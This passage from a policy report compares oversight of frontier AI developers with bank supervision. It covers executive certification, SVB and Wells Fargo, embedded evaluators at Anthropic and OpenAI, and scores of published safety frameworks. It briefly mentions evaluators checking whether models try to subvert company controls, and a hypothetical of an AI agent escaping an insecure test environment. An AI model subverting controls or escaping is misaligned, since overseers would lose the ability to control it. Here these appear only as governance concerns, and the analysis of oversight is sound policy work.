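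The certificate could also overload these people with paperwork. According to Coates and Srinivasan, corporate directors who discussed Sarbanes-Oxley with researchers worried that the focus on compliance took attention away from managing risk. Good safety researchers are scarce, and documenting tests for lawyers would leave them less time for testing. Money would be a smaller problem, because even Iliev's $528,000 is only about 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer counts as large. A legislator could limit the paperwork by asking for sub-certifications only from the dozen or so people who run tests, security and releases, and only on facts they know first-hand.

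False precision is harder to prevent, because officials and journalists like numbers. If a filter blocks all 300 dangerous requests in a test, the company can be about 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than 1% of similar requests (with a 1% miss rate, the chance of no misses in 300 tries is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%). A certificate might shorten this to "our filter is 99% effective". Attackers also try other kinds of requests, and the miss rate against a determined attacker could be many times higher. It would help to require that each figure appear with the number of tests, their source and their known gaps, though readers might still remember only the 99%.

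Certification also risks creating scapegoats. Scrushy blamed his finance chiefs, and an AI executive could as easily blame the head of testing who signed a supporting statement. New York's rule partly addresses this by requiring the highest-ranking executive to sign alongside the specialist. The law could also state that relying on a sub-certification is no defence for an executive who ignored an obvious warning. Heavy criminal penalties might make the problem worse, since a talented researcher has little reason to become risk officer if an honest mistake about an uncertain test could lead to prosecution. Civil penalties for careless statements, with prison only for deliberate lies, would deter both without driving away the people the company most needs.

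A developer that admits a failure and fixes it should face a much smaller penalty than one that hides the same failure, so that the law doesn't reward silence. New York's acknowledgement form is a good start, but a company will use it only if it expects officials to treat a failure it admits more leniently than one they discover. An AI agency would need enough inspectors to make discovery likely, and it would have to avoid punishing the first developer that admits to something embarrassing.

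## Bank supervision as a model for AI developers

Bank supervisors can read a bank's internal documents, question its staff and require it to fix problems while it is still profitable, without waiting for its chief executive to sign a certificate. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has compared the outside evaluators now working in its offices to the examiners regulators place in the largest banks. The evaluators have desks and company laptops, but unlike examiners they cannot order the company to change anything.

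### How supervision differs from enforcing rules

Bank supervisors examine the whole firm and ask whether its managers understand and control its risks, rather than only looking for violations to penalize. In the United States, most of this work falls to the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Their examiners can object to an "unsafe or unsound" practice even if no regulation specifically forbids it.

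Most banks have a full examination every 12 or 18 months, and dedicated teams watch the largest ones all year. Under the CAMELS system, examiners grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The management grade reflects how well the board and executives run the bank and control its risks.

Banks are not allowed to publish their grades or the examiners' findings. This confidentiality encourages managers to be candid and prevents a bad grade from causing a run on the bank. Federal law also lets a bank give its supervisor legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Without that protection, a bank's lawyers would often advise it to withhold its frankest discussions of risk.

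### One finding from discovery to sanction

Suppose examiners at a bank with $200 billion in assets discover that its traders exceeded a risk limit eleven times in a year. The chief risk officer objected each time, but nobody told the board. The case could then escalate as follows:

1. The examiners discuss the problem with managers and send the board a confidential letter. It contains a "matter requiring attention", or one requiring immediate attention if the problem is serious, and usually a deadline.
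2. The bank names an executive to fix the problem and submits a plan. Internal audit tests the repair, and the examiners decide whether to close the finding.
3. If the repair is late or poor, the examiners lower the bank's management grade. The bank may lose its "well managed" status, which makes it harder for its parent company to buy other firms or enter new businesses.
4. The supervisor and the board sign a memorandum of understanding, which is still confidential and which a court would not enforce.
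5. The supervisor issues a public order that is legally binding, often with a fine. The bank can contest it before an administrative judge and then in court.
6. If the problem is severe enough, the supervisor limits the bank's growth or removes the people responsible.

Wells Fargo reached the last stage. To meet sales targets, its employees had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk controls. The cap lasted until June 2025. A growth cap costs a bank potential profit every quarter, so it gives managers a much stronger reason to finish fixing the problems than a single fine does. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer might be a freeze on the computing power it uses for training.

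However, the sanction came very late. A 2017 OCC review found that the agency's examiners had known in 2010 of hundreds of whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices.

### The structures banks must have

The Federal Reserve requires bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $50 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board. An independent director must chair it, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The committee must meet at least quarterly and keep full records. At companies with $100 billion or more, the chief risk officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and the officer's pay must be consistent with assessing risk objectively.

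The OCC's heightened standards of 2014, in Appendix D to 12 CFR Part 30, apply the three lines model in more detail:

- Business units are responsible for the risks they create.
- An independent risk management unit monitors those risks. No executive from a business unit may oversee it, and the board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and pay of its head.
- Internal audit tests whether the whole arrangement works and has unrestricted access to the board's audit committee.

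The risk unit must also tell the board about significant disagreements with a business unit or the chief executive. In the example above, the chief risk officer would have had to report the traders' breaches to the directors. The EU Code of Practice borrows much of this vocabulary but imposes no such duty. At a large national bank, a head of research who also ran the monitoring team would fail the OCC's test. The standards are guidelines, but the OCC can require a bank that doesn't meet them to submit a plan, and can then enforce that plan with an order.

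The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, published a similar set of principles in 2015, *Corporate governance principles for banks*. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, a chief risk officer should not also be the chief operating officer, finance chief or head of audit. If a bank dismisses its chief risk officer, it should generally disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Frontier developers could adopt that last practice with very little effort.

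### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was subject to many of these requirements and failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr and published that April, disclosed supervisory records that normally stay confidential. The bank's assets had tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

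Examiners noticed many of the weaknesses:

- In November 2021, they issued six findings on liquidity, including weaknesses in the bank's stress tests and its plan for an emergency.
- In May 2022, they criticised the board's oversight, the risk management programme and internal audit.
- In August 2022, they downgraded the bank's governance and began work on a memorandum of understanding.
- In March 2023, the memorandum was still unfinished. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

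When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had seen problems with how the bank managed interest-rate risk in earlier examinations, but they issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. When the bank's model showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions to make the risk look smaller. The bank had no chief risk officer for several months of 2022, and supervisors did not publicly sanction it for the vacancy before it failed.

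In his review, Barr blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but also the supervisors, who had rated the bank's governance satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 despite repeatedly observing weaknesses. Supervisory staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. To discourage delay, Barr suggested that banks with poor governance might have to hold extra capital or limit executives' incentive pay until they improved.

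Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its examiners had access, legal authority and a fairly accurate list of its problems. This is strong evidence against assuming that better access for supervisors will make AI safer. An AI supervisor might similarly learn that a developer's test environment is insecure, give the developer six months to write a plan for fixing it, and still be reviewing the plan when an AI agent escapes.

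### Changes in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since narrowed supervision. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve matters requiring attention for violations of law and for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund. The following month, the Federal Reserve published operating principles in which it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid giving too much attention to procedures and documentation.

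The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings for large bank holding companies in November 2025. A company receives separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Previously, a company lost its well-managed status if it received a single "deficient" rating. Now it loses that status only if it receives two such ratings or one at the lowest level. Under the new rule, SVB's 2022 downgrade for governance would not by itself have ended its well-managed status.

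In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets, which would leave only the largest banks covered. Congress then made more small banks eligible for examination every 18 months instead of every 12. Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026) explains that the asset limit rose from $3 billion to $6 billion and that banks still need a management grade of 1 or 2 to qualify.

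Supporters of these changes argue that examiners had come to care more about paperwork than about the risks that cause banks to fail. The SVB case gives this argument some support, since examiners criticised the bank's governance at length but issued a formal finding on interest-rate risk only about four months before it failed. However, the changes make bank supervision harder to copy for AI. Examiners of AI developers will often have good evidence of bad management but little evidence of how much harm it might cause, so requiring them to show probable material harm could block most of their findings.

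### Wills on supervising frontier developers

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by the legal scholar Peter Wills, is the fullest proposal to adapt supervision to AI. It defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. Congress or another legislature would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Public officials would then read the developer's safety tests and internal documents, attend meetings and interview employees at all levels.

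The officials would start gently, for example by passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. They could also monitor unannounced models that a developer uses internally. Wills argues that this approach suits a technology whose gravest risks are still speculative, because a government can build expertise now and impose stricter requirements only if it finds reason to.

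His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, examines why supervisors often use their power effectively despite sometimes limited accountability. He concedes that discretion can become arbitrary, that companies may not know how to comply, and that overzealous officials could block useful inventions.

Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on Wills's work. He argues that inspections at fixed intervals cannot keep up with complex, fast-moving companies, and that supervisors need long experience of one firm. An examiner who has followed a developer for two years would notice if it quietly dropped a test that a visitor might not know had ever existed. Bennett finds finance a more useful comparison than nuclear power, even though a nuclear accident looks more like an AI catastrophe. He sees an office inside the company as only one possible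 feature of continuous supervision.

No US law gives officials the powers that Wills describes. New York's new AI office is part of an agency that supervises banks, but the law does not let it place examiners inside a developer.

Other proposals borrow parts of bank supervision. A 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would have a government agency examine developers and receive their confidential filings. Developers would report quarterly on how far AI had automated their research. The agency could issue emergency orders, subject to prompt court review. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred aviation as a model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and an agency able to block or withdraw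 dangerous models.

An alternative model is FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory organisation, which writes rules for brokers and enforces them under a government agency's oversight. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a similar body for AI. Its rules would bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. This might solve the shortage of expertise, since the industry would pay for the staff and supply much of the knowledge. It also makes regulatory capture easier, which Lawfare proposes to address by carefully designing the body's governance and its relationship with the agency.

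### Ball and Ramakrishnan on regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. A rule about models can quickly become outdated, because developers can make a smaller model more capable by giving it more time to reason or training it on a larger model's answers. A rule about uses may apply to thousands of ordinary businesses and still miss what happens inside the developer. A law that covered companies based on a measure such as their total spending on AI research would reach the security, staffing and internal experiments that affect all of their models.

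Bank supervision works in much the same way, since examiners supervise a bank and not each loan. But the paper is mainly about whom a law should cover. It does not choose a supervisor or specify its powers, so a legislator could accept the argument and require only an annual disclosure. A threshold based on spending might also miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois partly follow this approach, since their heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as its models. Their governance duties apply to the company, while the transparency reports still concern individual models.

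### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They would also report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

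Anthropic first chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, and that no standards exist for access or reporting. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group, whereas a bank could not hire its examiner or go into business with one.

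The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is more independent. Six METR staff members have had offices, company hardware and access to internal tools at Anthropic since October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, subject to redactions of customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. It may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

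OpenAI began its own programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the company's controls. They may publicly explain the limits of their work.

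OpenAI's assessors work under considerable limits. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the basic criticism that the assessment does not look independent.

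*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which is less demanding than the pledge. One of the four assignments also mixes assessment with operations, because Goodfire will help monitor training runs and improve alignment. If Goodfire later assesses whether that monitoring is effective, it will be assessing its own work.

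| Proposal | Who supervises | Access | Power | Progress by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | Public officials | Documents, meetings and staff at all levels | Require changes, delay releases, revoke licences | Not enacted |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Left open | Left open | Left open | State laws partly base coverage on company size |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR; Faculty also chosen | METR: similar to internal risk staff | METR: publish without approval | METR started in October |
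| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Four outside organisations | Agreed separately with each | Publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Pilot announced in November |

Evaluators without formal powers can still influence a company by informing the public. In November, in work separate from the embedded programme, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A bank examiner's report would have stayed secret. But according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's conclusions harder to check. METR also had no power to require a slowdown.

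### Capital ratios and safety tests

International rules require a bank to hold common equity equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus buffers. An examiner who doubts the quality of a bank's loans can demand more capital, which absorbs losses even if nobody foresaw their source. An AI supervisor has no comparable buffer to demand and could require more tests or a delay, but neither would pay for the damage if a model escaped.

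Supporters can reply that capital figures can also be misleading. SVB reported capital above the required minimum, partly because accounting rules let it leave out losses of about $15 billion, nearly as much as its total equity, on bonds it planned to keep. Its supervisors also had to judge its managers, and an AI supervisor could do the same. This argument is persuasive for questions such as whether anyone listened to the risk officer. Judging how dangerous a model is would be much harder, because AI supervisors lack the decades of failures that taught bank examiners which weaknesses tend to precede a collapse.

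### What the state offers in return

Banks accept intrusive supervision in exchange for government support. The government insures their deposits and lends to them in a crisis, so it has money at risk and can reasonably insist on seeing how they behave. Insured depositors also have little reason to monitor their bank, which leaves the job to the state. AI developers receive no such support and could fairly ask why they should accept examiners.

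Wills answers that aviation, nuclear power and drug safety also have supervisors, justified by the harm a failure could cause to others. People who might die in an AI-enabled attack have even less opportunity to monitor the developer than depositors have to monitor a bank. The moral argument is sound, but it may not persuade a legislature. Congress could create a bargain by exempting supervised developers from state laws, but that would give up the duties those laws impose before anyone knew whether federal supervision worked.

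The state can close a failing bank over a weekend and transfer its deposits to another bank, but it cannot retrieve model weights that a thief has copied. An AI supervisor would therefore have to act earlier and on less evidence than a bank supervisor.

### Skilled examiners

A supervisor needs people who understand the technology and will work for a government salary. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objected to Anthropic's comparison on these grounds. He argued that large banks have teams of resident examiners and processes that have been examined for decades, while six people would struggle just to read a developer's risk reviews and test results. Placing ten examiners at each of fifteen developers would take 150 people, more than the entire staff of the EU's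 AI Office in June 2026.

Wills thinks governments can attract talent by offering people the chance to serve the public and real authority over decisions. Funding outside government is also growing. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. This funding may lead to more trained evaluators, but a legislature that wants to hire them will have to compete with nonprofits and developers.

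### Secrecy and capture

Keeping supervisory grades secret is harder to justify for AI developers than for banks, because no depositors will withdraw their money if a developer receives a poor safety grade. But developers do have trade secrets and information that could help attackers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators that are new to it.

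A government examiner with a legal right to see everything would not need an invitation and would avoid much of this bargaining. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. They also admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

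An AI supervisor would, however, be a target for spies. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that US bank regulators plan to send and store less of banks' most sensitive data, partly by reading it on site. AI supervisors could treat developers' model weights and security plans the same way. METR has disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes no sensitive information was exposed.

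Confidential supervision also hides supervisors who have become too friendly with a firm. The US Government Accountability Office has repeatedly warned that the FDIC does not require the managers of its supervisory teams to rotate (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*). Rotation is harder with so few AI developers, and it conflicts with Bennett's wish for supervisors with long experience of a single company. As a compromise, the agency might keep specialists on one developer for three years and have a different team review a sample of their findings. It could also publish an annual report of aggregate results, as ARI suggests, but it should name any developer that leaves a serious finding open past its deadline.

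### A few firms that change quickly

Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a supervisor could know each one well. It could compare how they handle the same risk, as bank examiners do, and tell a developer that its competitors had already fixed a problem. But officials would hesitate to shut down one of three leading companies, especially if the government used its models.

The speed of change is a more serious problem. SVB tripled in size in two years, and its supervisors could not keep up. Supervisors can also be slow to record that a bank has fixed a problem. *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* (Campbell, 2026) describes an inspector general's finding that Federal Reserve staff took "several months" to do so, and an AI developer might release two new models in that time.

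Wills and Bennett reply that rigid rules would be slower still, and that continuous access lets officials notice a change before the company announces it. They are probably right that supervision can find problems faster than legislation, but SVB shows that it may not act on them faster. A legislature could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what happens when a deadline is missed. For example, the law could bar a developer from starting a larger training run if it had not resolved a serious security finding within 60 days, unless the head of the agency gave written permission and public reasons. Examiners would still have to judge whether the fix was adequate, but delay would no longer be the easiest choice for the company or the agency.

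## The mandates compared and what developers have put in place

Large US banks must have a prescribed risk structure, an independent risk officer and a board committee, and their examiners can order changes. No AI law combines all of these. In the table, "independent monitor" means someone who checks on risk and has no research, product or sales duties.

| Regime | Structure | Independent monitor | Resources | Board duty | Personal signature | Outside check | Sanction |
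|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, with AI Act Article 55 | Prescribed, with room for alternatives | Expected of larger signatories | Management body must oversee them | Committee or other independent body | No | AI Office; outside assurance "as appropriate" | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, for breaching the Act |
| AI Act Article 17, high-risk systems | Mostly open | No | Procedures for managing them | None specified | Company's declaration of conformity | Mostly self-assessment | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
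| Digital Services Act | Prescribed | Yes | Must be sufficient | Yearly review and active involvement | No | Yearly audit | Up to 6% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Open | No | Not mentioned | Directors receive staff reports | No | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Open | No | Not mentioned | None | No | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
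| Illinois, SB 315 | Open | No | Not mentioned | Directors receive staff reports | Lead auditor only | Yearly audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China | Partly prescribed | Ethics committee, in part | Must suit the service | None | No, but officials can fine managers | Officials review filings | Fines; suspension of the service |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Mostly open | Outside auditor | Not specified | Audit committee hears of weak controls | Chief executive and finance chief | Yearly audit, with exemptions | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilful false certificate |
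| US supervision of large banks | Prescribed | Yes | Examiners judge them | Risk committee | No | Continuous examination | Orders, fines, limits on growth |
| White House accord | Outline only | Not specified | Promise to "empower" a team | Independent committee | No yearly certificate | Outside auditor | None of its own |

The regimes that prescribe the most structure mostly derive from banking regulation. The American state laws began as transparency laws and let the company decide who monitors whom. A developer that operates only in the United States can therefore have its head of research supervise the team that checks her models.

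Few of the mandates require both an internal governance structure and an outside audit. The Digital Services Act requires both, but it covers very large online services, not model development as such. Under the Illinois law, an outside auditor will assess whether senior staff have real power, but the law doesn't require the company to give them any. The Code of Practice expects signatories to set up certain roles but doesn't require a yearly outside audit of whether those roles work.

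The column on resources is the vaguest. None of the AI regimes specifies a minimum number of people or a share of the company's computing power, so an official who thinks a risk team is too small has no legal minimum to cite. Almost none of the regimes gives anyone inside the company the power to stop a release. China's ethics committees can halt a project, but no AI law in the EU or the United States gives an employee that power, although some authorities can intervene from outside.

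### A developer with no risk officer

Suppose a Californian company has 900 employees, about $2 billion in annual revenue, and no risk officer or internal audit. In spring 2026 it released a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, twice the American threshold and twenty times the European one. It sells access to businesses in California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

The company's shares are not publicly traded, it runs no consumer service large enough for the Digital Services Act, and it sells nothing in China or for high-risk uses. It has signed neither the Code nor the White House accord. Its main duties are:

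| Date | Place | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Already due | California | Publish a framework, and a transparency report with each new model; run an anonymous staff channel; report incidents; send the state summaries of internal risk assessments |
| Already due | EU | Notify the Commission of the model; appoint a representative in the EU; test the model, manage its systemic risks, protect it and report serious incidents; publish a summary of the training data |
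| 1 January 2027 | New York | File a disclosure statement; describe governance "in detail"; report incidents within 72 hours |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois | Report incidents; run an anonymous staff channel |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois | Publish a framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Probably late 2028 or 2029 | Illinois | Publish the first audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it |

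These laws require companies to fill few roles, and none of those roles has to include authority over a release. Article 54 of the AI Act requires a company based outside the EU to have an authorised representative there, which can be a firm that does this for many clients. New York requires three contacts, and Illinois requires an auditor. Someone also has to run the staff channel and decide quickly whether an incident is reportable.

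A chief executive who wanted to do the minimum could leave all the compliance work to the general counsel. The general counsel would write one framework for all three states, state in it that senior leaders oversee safety, and hope that New York accepted this as a detailed description. The Illinois auditor might then be the first outsider legally required to ask whether anyone at the company can resist the chief executive. The public would probably wait about two years to read what the auditor found.

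Signing the voluntary Code would change the company's organisation more than all the binding laws together. The company is too large for the relief that smaller signatories get, so to benefit from the Code's presumption of compliance it would need a board committee or similar body, an executive outside research to handle monitoring, and someone responsible for assurance, supported by internal audit or an equivalent.

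The company could easily afford these people. Ten specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million, or 0.25% of its revenue. But California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, a fifth of that cost and less than four and a half hours of the company's sales. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $60 million, which is a stronger incentive if the AI Office can connect poor organisation to a breach of Article 55.

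Even if the company obeys every law that applies to it:

- The chief executive may overrule every internal objection to a release, unless the framework forbids it.
- She may dismiss a risk officer without the board's approval. Whistleblower law protects some reports of danger, but does not give the officer a secure post.
- The company may leave its safety testers waiting behind the product teams for computing power.
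- It never has to create an internal audit function.
- No executive has to certify that the safety procedures work.

### What the published frameworks contain

Developers could fill these gaps voluntarily, but few have documented doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. It used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the work.

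A framework scores 0% for a practice it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial account, 50% for a moderate one, and 75% for a substantial one. Scores of 90% and 100% are for excellent or exemplary detail. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

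The median score for risk governance was 20%, between a bare mention and a partial account. The table shows seven of the twelve companies and three of the governance criteria.

| Developer | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 38% | 25% | 25% | 10% or less |
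| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |

Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, for a sentence that made its framework subject to the company's normal governance, "including independent internal audit". It lost marks because the sentence left unclear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedures.

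Companies did much better on release decisions, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for defining how they decide whether to go ahead. Most have therefore described a decision process, but far fewer have described anyone independent who can challenge the decision or check it later.

A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance and between 39% and 54% on the other three subjects. Stelling and colleagues suggest that on governance, companies may mainly need to adopt practices that banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago, whereas nobody may yet have a good method for some of the risk analysis. This reading is plausible, and it weakens the excuse that AI is too new for proper risk governance.

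However, the best practices may be easier to promise than to carry out. Several of the highest individual scores went to companies that don't build the most capable models and may face less pressure to act on what they wrote. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. And the scores measure whether a framework describes a practice, not how well the practice works, so a company could score highly for an audit even if its auditor is incompetent.

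### Later grades and revised policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine developers, although not every expert graded every subject. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

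Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mission, so the grades cover risk officers and auditors less than their title suggests. The index assesses risk ownership and independent oversight under safety frameworks, where Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results and safeguards. They found no clear authority over safety decisions and no audit mechanism at Google DeepMind. They also found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits.

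In 2025 the Future of Life Institute had compared eight developers with Commitment 8 of the Code and found gaps broadly similar to those Stelling and colleagues found. Its comparison sheet presents the Code's conditions for the presumption as duties, so a gap on the sheet is not necessarily a breach. The agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the institute's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though the institute's own reviewers decide the grades.

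Anthropic has since revised the Responsible Scaling Policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards fell short. Anthropic published long explanations for the change, and Stelling and colleagues contrast these with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

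The revision weakened Anthropic's commitments more than the oversight of them. The index still credits the company with a Responsible Scaling Officer, outside checks of whether it follows its procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports. But an officer who faithfully enforces a weaker policy provides less protection, and a score for governance alone would not reflect that.

Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because they found it more comprehensive. If a company's legally binding framework contains less than its voluntary policy, the attorney general may be unable to penalise the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the policy. The attorney general could still act if the company made a false statement about following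 the policy.

### Missing or undisclosed

Researchers who read only public documents cannot tell whether a company lacks a governance structure or has one it hasn't disclosed. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA all scored zero on internal audit, but listed companies of their size almost certainly have internal auditors who examine their accounts. It is not known whether those auditors ever examine AI risk.

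A company's score can fall without any known change inside the company, as Google DeepMind's did. An earlier version of its framework named three councils that might review its response to a dangerous capability. The September 2025 version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score for advice and challenge. The new wording would apply whether or not the company still uses the councils.

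The French developer Mistral received an F for its safety framework because it had not published one, despite promising in 2024 that it would. It has signed the EU Code, which requires signatories with a model that poses systemic risk to give the AI Office a framework but does not require them to publish it in full. The AI Office may therefore know who is responsible for risk at Mistral even though the public does not.

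The evidence is firmer where a company's own document describes the weakness. OpenAI's framework allows its leaders to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse their decision, which is a safeguard if the committee learns of the dispute in time. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions under the earlier policy, and the yearly outside review covered only procedure. Private documents might show that these arrangements work better than they appear to, but the limits are written into the companies' own policies.

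Companies' practices can also fall short of their written policies. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the report that normally contains them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

Surveys can fill some of the gaps if companies answer them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies took part in the institute's survey for its winter index. Five also answered in 2026, but xAI declined for the first time since the index began. The institute cannot independently verify the answers.

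The signatories of the White House accord have promised appointments for the end of December, which may provide better evidence. An announcement that names an auditor and defines the assignment would show that a structure exists, but it would be weak evidence that the auditor can see the most important records.

### A proposal for internal audit

Developers already hire outsiders to test models and certify their computer security. Gomez and colleagues report little evidence of independent checks on company-wide governance or on whether staff follow the safety framework. They propose that developers adapt internal audit to provide these checks, which would also give signatories of the Code a way to meet its assurance condition.

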